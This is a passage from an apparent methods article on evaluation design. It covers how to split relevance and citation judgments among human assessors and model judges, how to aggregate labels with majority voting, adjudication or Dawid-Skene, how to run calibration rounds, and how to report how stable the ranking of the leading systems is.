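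They also found that one person should rate all the systems' translations of a document. For English to German, this roughly doubled stability compared with assigning translations freely. If a strict assessor reads P's answer and a lenient one reads Q's, the difference in strictness looks like a difference in quality, but most of the effect of strictness cancels out when one assessor reads both.

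However, writing new topics takes time, and in the example a second assessor becomes worthwhile once writing a topic takes longer than four judging slots. *Intelligent Topic Selection for Low-Cost Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Kutlu, Elsayed and Lease, 2017) reports that NIST has traditionally spent about four hours on each topic. It also cites data in which assessors judged 128 documents for a topic at a median of 9 seconds each, or about 19 minutes per topic. At those speeds, writing a topic takes as long as 12 or 13 slots, and judging each topic twice would lower the variance by about a tenth for the same money.

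Kutlu and colleagues studied a related choice between judging a few documents for each of many topics (shallow judging) and many documents for each of a few topics (deep judging). When an algorithm chose the topics, shallow judging worked better if a topic took five minutes or less to write, but deep judging did comparatively better as topics took longer to write.

### When one assessor judges everything

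The argument for single labels fails if the same person or model provides all the labels, because one judge's fixed preferences do not average out over topics. The table applies this to the budget example, assuming that such preferences account for all of the assessor variance of 0.02.

| Who judges | Variance of P's average lead |
|---|---|
| 100 assessors, one topic each | 0.0006 |
| 10 assessors, 10 topics each | 0.0024 |
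| 2 assessors, 50 different topics each | 0.0104 |
| 2 assessors, both judging the same 50 topics | 0.0108 |
| 1 assessor or model, 100 topics | 0.0204 |

Adding a second assessor nearly halves the variance, and it makes little difference whether the two judge the same topics or different ones. Running one model twice doesn't add an assessor, because the model's preferences stay the same.

Results also look more certain than they are when an analysis ignores that the same people judged many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, used data from 123 people who had all rated the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. In a simulated comparison of two models with 5,000 ratings, the p-value was 0.019 when they ignored who had given each rating and 0.045 when they accounted for it. For comments that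 crowd workers had rated in batches of 20, accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed to find a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

Real raters' preferences are only partly fixed, and the translation data show why this matters for dividing the work. For English to Chinese, rankings were more stable when a few raters did most of the rating, while for English to German they were more stable with equal shares. Pairs of English–Chinese raters agreed more than English–German pairs on the overall ranking (a tau of 0.85 against 0.69) but less on single documents (0.29 against 0.40). The English–Chinese raters' differences seem to have been mostly noise that averaged out over many documents, so relying on a few raters did little harm. An evaluator can't know this in advance, and Riley and colleagues still recommend equal shares.

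Some topics still need a second assessor, because disagreement can't be measured from single labels. Judging 80 topics once and 10 twice raises the variance only slightly, from 0.0006 to about 0.00065.

### Estimating a rate

An assessor's general strictness mostly cancels out when systems are ranked, but it directly affects an estimated rate. Suppose the rates at which assessors judge citations unsupported have a standard deviation of five percentage points, and two assessors divide a random sample of 1,000 citations, about 10% of which are unsupported. The choice of assessors then contributes an error of about 3.5 points, while the choice of citations contributes only about one. Doubling the number of citations would reduce the combined error from 3.7 points to 3.6, whereas dividing the original 1,000 among ten assessors would reduce it to 1.8.

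A change of assessors can also look like a change in the system. In *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), which analyses scores for recordings of an AI agent's interviews, the reviewer's identity predicted a score far better than the fortnight the recording came from. A reviewer could be stricter than others on graded questions but more lenient about serious faults, so a single correction for strictness would not have worked. The paper recommends giving part of every batch to two reviewers and keeping at least one reviewer on all batches. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a new batch is worse or its reviewers are harsher.

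Choosing the double-judged sample at random is simple but wasteful when bad citations are rare. Suppose an assessor flags 100 of 1,000 citations. A random sample of 200 would contain only about 20 of the flags. Instead, a second assessor could judge all 100 flagged citations and 100 of the other 900, mixed together so that nothing reveals the first verdict. If the second assessor flags 60 of the first group and 4 of the second, the four stand for about 36 citations in the full set, and:

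flag-specific agreement = 2 × 60 / (100 + 96) = 0.61

The weak point is the four flags, since one more or fewer would change the estimated total by nine.

The direction of disagreements matters as well as their number. In *SurveyReview* (2026), a benchmark for tools that evaluate survey articles, two annotators labelled 280 items and disagreed on 70, by one level in 48 cases and by two in 22. The paper concludes that most disagreements are "local rather than systematic". But an annotator who always scores one level lower also produces one-level disagreements, and these would shift an average score. A table of both annotators' labels would show whether one of them consistently scored lower.

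A double-judged sample also supplies the human labels for correcting an automated judge's rate, provided the assessors cannot see the judge's verdicts.

### Deciding on single claims

Here, extra labels for the same item are worth collecting. In the example with 1,000 claims, only 30% of the claims that a single checker flagged were actually unsupported. If three such checkers made independent errors, 96% of the claims that all three flagged would be unsupported. Shared errors reduce this gain, so it is better to combine a person and a model than two similar models.

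An operator should also test a judge on individual items before relying on it to score them. Hwang and colleagues compared a language model's scores for research reports with experts' preferences. The correlation was 0.40 for the ranking of six systems and only 0.25 for individual reports. On pairs where the experts agreed, the correlations were 0.60 and 0.36, respectively. Success in ranking systems is therefore weak evidence that a judge can reliably accept or reject a particular answer.

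### Combining several labels

Majority voting is cheap, easy to explain and good at correcting independent mistakes, but it can make labels less accurate on items that most assessors get wrong. If only 40% of assessors would notice that a source lacks a crucial detail, one assessor gets the label right 40% of the time and a majority of three only 35%. The majority label also doesn't show how close the vote was.

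Adjudication works well when assessors disagree because one of them missed a line. It takes more work and gives one person's reading extra weight. In a follow-up to their study, Hwang and colleagues had experts review 151 cases where the experts and the model had disagreed about whether part of a report was relevant. The experts could keep their label, switch to the model's or call the difference subjective. They kept their own label only about 15% to 17% of the time. They tended to switch on questions near their field, and more often called the difference subjective on questions about their own research. The outcome depended on the adjudicator's expertise, and perhaps on seeing the model's reasoning.

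Adjudication also leaves shared mistakes in place, and it can make the labels look more certain than they were. Evaluators should therefore publish the level of agreement from before disputes were settled. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey for which 32 annotators worked in pairs to code research papers, reports pre-adjudication agreement of 89.8% and a kappa of 0.87 on its main category. The researchers assumed that both annotators had chosen the final label wherever the log showed no disagreement, so any unlogged dispute counts as agreement.

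A method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 estimates how reliable each assessor is when the right answers are unknown. It starts with a provisional label for each item, such as the majority's, and calculates each assessor's error rates against those labels. It then uses the error rates to calculate how likely each label is to be right, recalculates the error rates from those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

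Suppose the method finds that 10% of citations are unsupported. Assessor A catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others, while B and C each catch 60% and wrongly flag 20%. If only A flags a citation, the odds that it is unsupported are:

(0.10 / 0.90) × (0.90 / 0.05) × (0.40 / 0.80)² = 0.50

The probability that the first citation is bad is 33%. If B and C flag a citation and A passes it, the same calculation gives about 10%. A majority vote would accept the first citation and reject the second, although the first is more likely to be bad.

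Knowing each labeller's accuracy can also reduce the number of labels needed. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) simulated ten labellers and a budget of 15,000 labels. With accurate labellers and five labels per item, weighting votes by accuracy lowered the error rate only slightly, from 0.86% for a plain majority to 0.83%. The paper's own method stops collecting labels for an item once confidence is high enough, and it covered about 50% more items in one setting and 23% more in another.

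Dawid and Skene's basic method assumes that every item has one true label and that assessors err independently. Simulated assessors are easier to model this way than real ones. If three language models make the same mistake and one careful person disagrees, the method may treat the person as unreliable and give their later labels less weight. Dorner and Hardt cite work on training classifiers in which statistical models of repeated labels beat majority voting when the models' assumptions held, but could fail when they did not. Including some items with carefully checked answers would help reveal such a failure.

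An evaluator can also keep all the labels and use their spread as the reference. A citation that six of ten people accept then differs from one that all ten accept, though both have the same majority label. This suits questions on which reasonable people differ, but it takes many assessors. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) simulated comparisons of two models using data on toxic comments, chatbot safety and similar subjects. For scoring against the spread of labels, more than ten raters per item usually worked best, and about 1,000 labels in total could be enough.

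Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude from this work that the usual one to five raters are often too few. They agree with the case for single labels when the target is the majority's label, since adding items then helps more than adding raters. When ten raters judge whether a citation supports a claim, a seven-to-three split may only mean that three of them missed a line. It makes sense to correct such mistakes first and keep the full spread of labels only for disagreements that remain after every rater has seen the relevant passage.

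### Before anyone starts judging

Good instructions can prevent some disagreements, but assessors in the 2025 relabelling still disagreed about an ambiguous query when they had the same written narrative. A narrative is worth writing anyway, because it tells later assessors whose need they are judging for. It also helps if assessors practise applying it to some documents before their labels count. Kutlu and colleagues point to a TREC track where a later study found high and unexplained disagreement. That track had no such practice period and much shorter topic preparation, and either difference could have been the cause.

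Before assessors judge citations, the evaluator should give them all the same list of claims and check that each claim makes sense on its own. When Hwang and colleagues gave people and a model the same claims, many of the remaining disagreements involved one system, Elicit, whose claims the assessors often found confusing. Excluding Elicit raised agreement by six percentage points, both on whether a claim was fully supported and on whether a citation supported its claim.

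The instructions then have to say how much an assessor may infer. The protocol that Rehman and colleagues gave their two annotators is a useful model:

- A statement passes if the text contains it or if it follows by a clear and direct inference.
- A compound statement fails if an important part lacks support.
- Annotators use only the text in front of them, without outside knowledge or web searches.
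- In doubtful cases they follow the most literal evidence and may leave a note.

The two annotators agreed on at least 95% of the items. The protocol may explain only part of this agreement, because there was no comparison group without it and most statements were plainly supported.

This protocol has no middle grade. An evaluation that keeps "partial support" needs a rule for when to assign it, such as requiring the source to state at least one complete fact from the claim, not merely share its subject. Assessors are more likely to agree on questions of fact than on questions of degree. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, reviewers differed in strictness on questions such as how long a pause is too long, but hardly at all on whether the video froze. "Does the source give this date?" should likewise cause fewer disputes than "How well does the source support this sentence?"

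Calibration rounds show whether assessors understand the rules. The annotators for *Protection Is Not One Event* had to score at least 95% on a 100-item test, and all 32 passed. A pass mark can exclude careless annotators, but it doesn't show what training changed. To measure that change, assessors should label one set of items independently, discuss their disagreements, and then label a second set of similar difficulty. Reusing the first set would partly test whether they remember the discussion. If kappa was 0.40 on the first set and 0.60 on the second, the report should give both figures.

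Low agreement after calibration is a reason to delay the evaluation. For *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a non-expert and a professional annotation team labelled 90 items from an astronomy pilot, with a kappa of only 0.17. The paper concludes that no judge, human or automated, can be validated against such labels. The plan is to use fewer categories with checkable conditions, and to require a measured level of human agreement before scoring any judge. The categories may not be the only cause of the low agreement, though, because one set of labels came from a non-expert.

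### Checking the leading systems

An overall agreement figure can hide uncertainty about the best systems. When Hwang and colleagues compared one of the best systems with the weakest, the model's verdicts matched the experts' preferences 84% of the time. For the two best systems, they matched 43% of the time, with ties counted as a separate outcome. Anyone who publishes a ranking should therefore report how reliable the order of the top two systems is.

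If two or more assessors have judged the same topics, the check needs no new labels:

1. Score every system with each assessor's labels separately and list the resulting rankings.
2. Build many mixed label sets as Voorhees did, with a randomly chosen assessor for each topic. Parry and colleagues used 10,000.
3. Report the swap probability for the two leading systems, which is the share of mixed sets that reverse their usual order.

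Suppose P leads Q by 0.04 over 20 topics with assessor A's labels, but trails by 0.01 with B's. On a typical topic, the two assessors' estimates of P's lead differ by 0.20. In the mixed sets, P leads by 0.015 on average, but Q leads in about a quarter of them. Reporting only A's result would hide how much the ranking depends on whose labels are used.

The first step keeps the rankings separate because mixing assessors averages out their fixed preferences. If one model will judge everything in practice, it is fairer to compare its complete ranking with another judge's. The swap probability also treats the 20 topics as given. If topics vary as much as in the budget example, redrawing both topics and assessors raises the probability to about 38%.

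Changing the judge or the rule can change a rate substantially without changing any ranking, so rates need a different kind of check from rankings. The report should name the judge and its version, print the prompt, and state how much of each source the judge read and how it counted partial support. For example, an evaluator might write that a named model read the full cited pages and flagged 12% of 1,000 citations, counting partial support as support, and that the rate would be 19% if partial support counted as failure. The human labels for the double-judged sample should appear next to the model's so readers can recalculate the rate under the rule they prefer.
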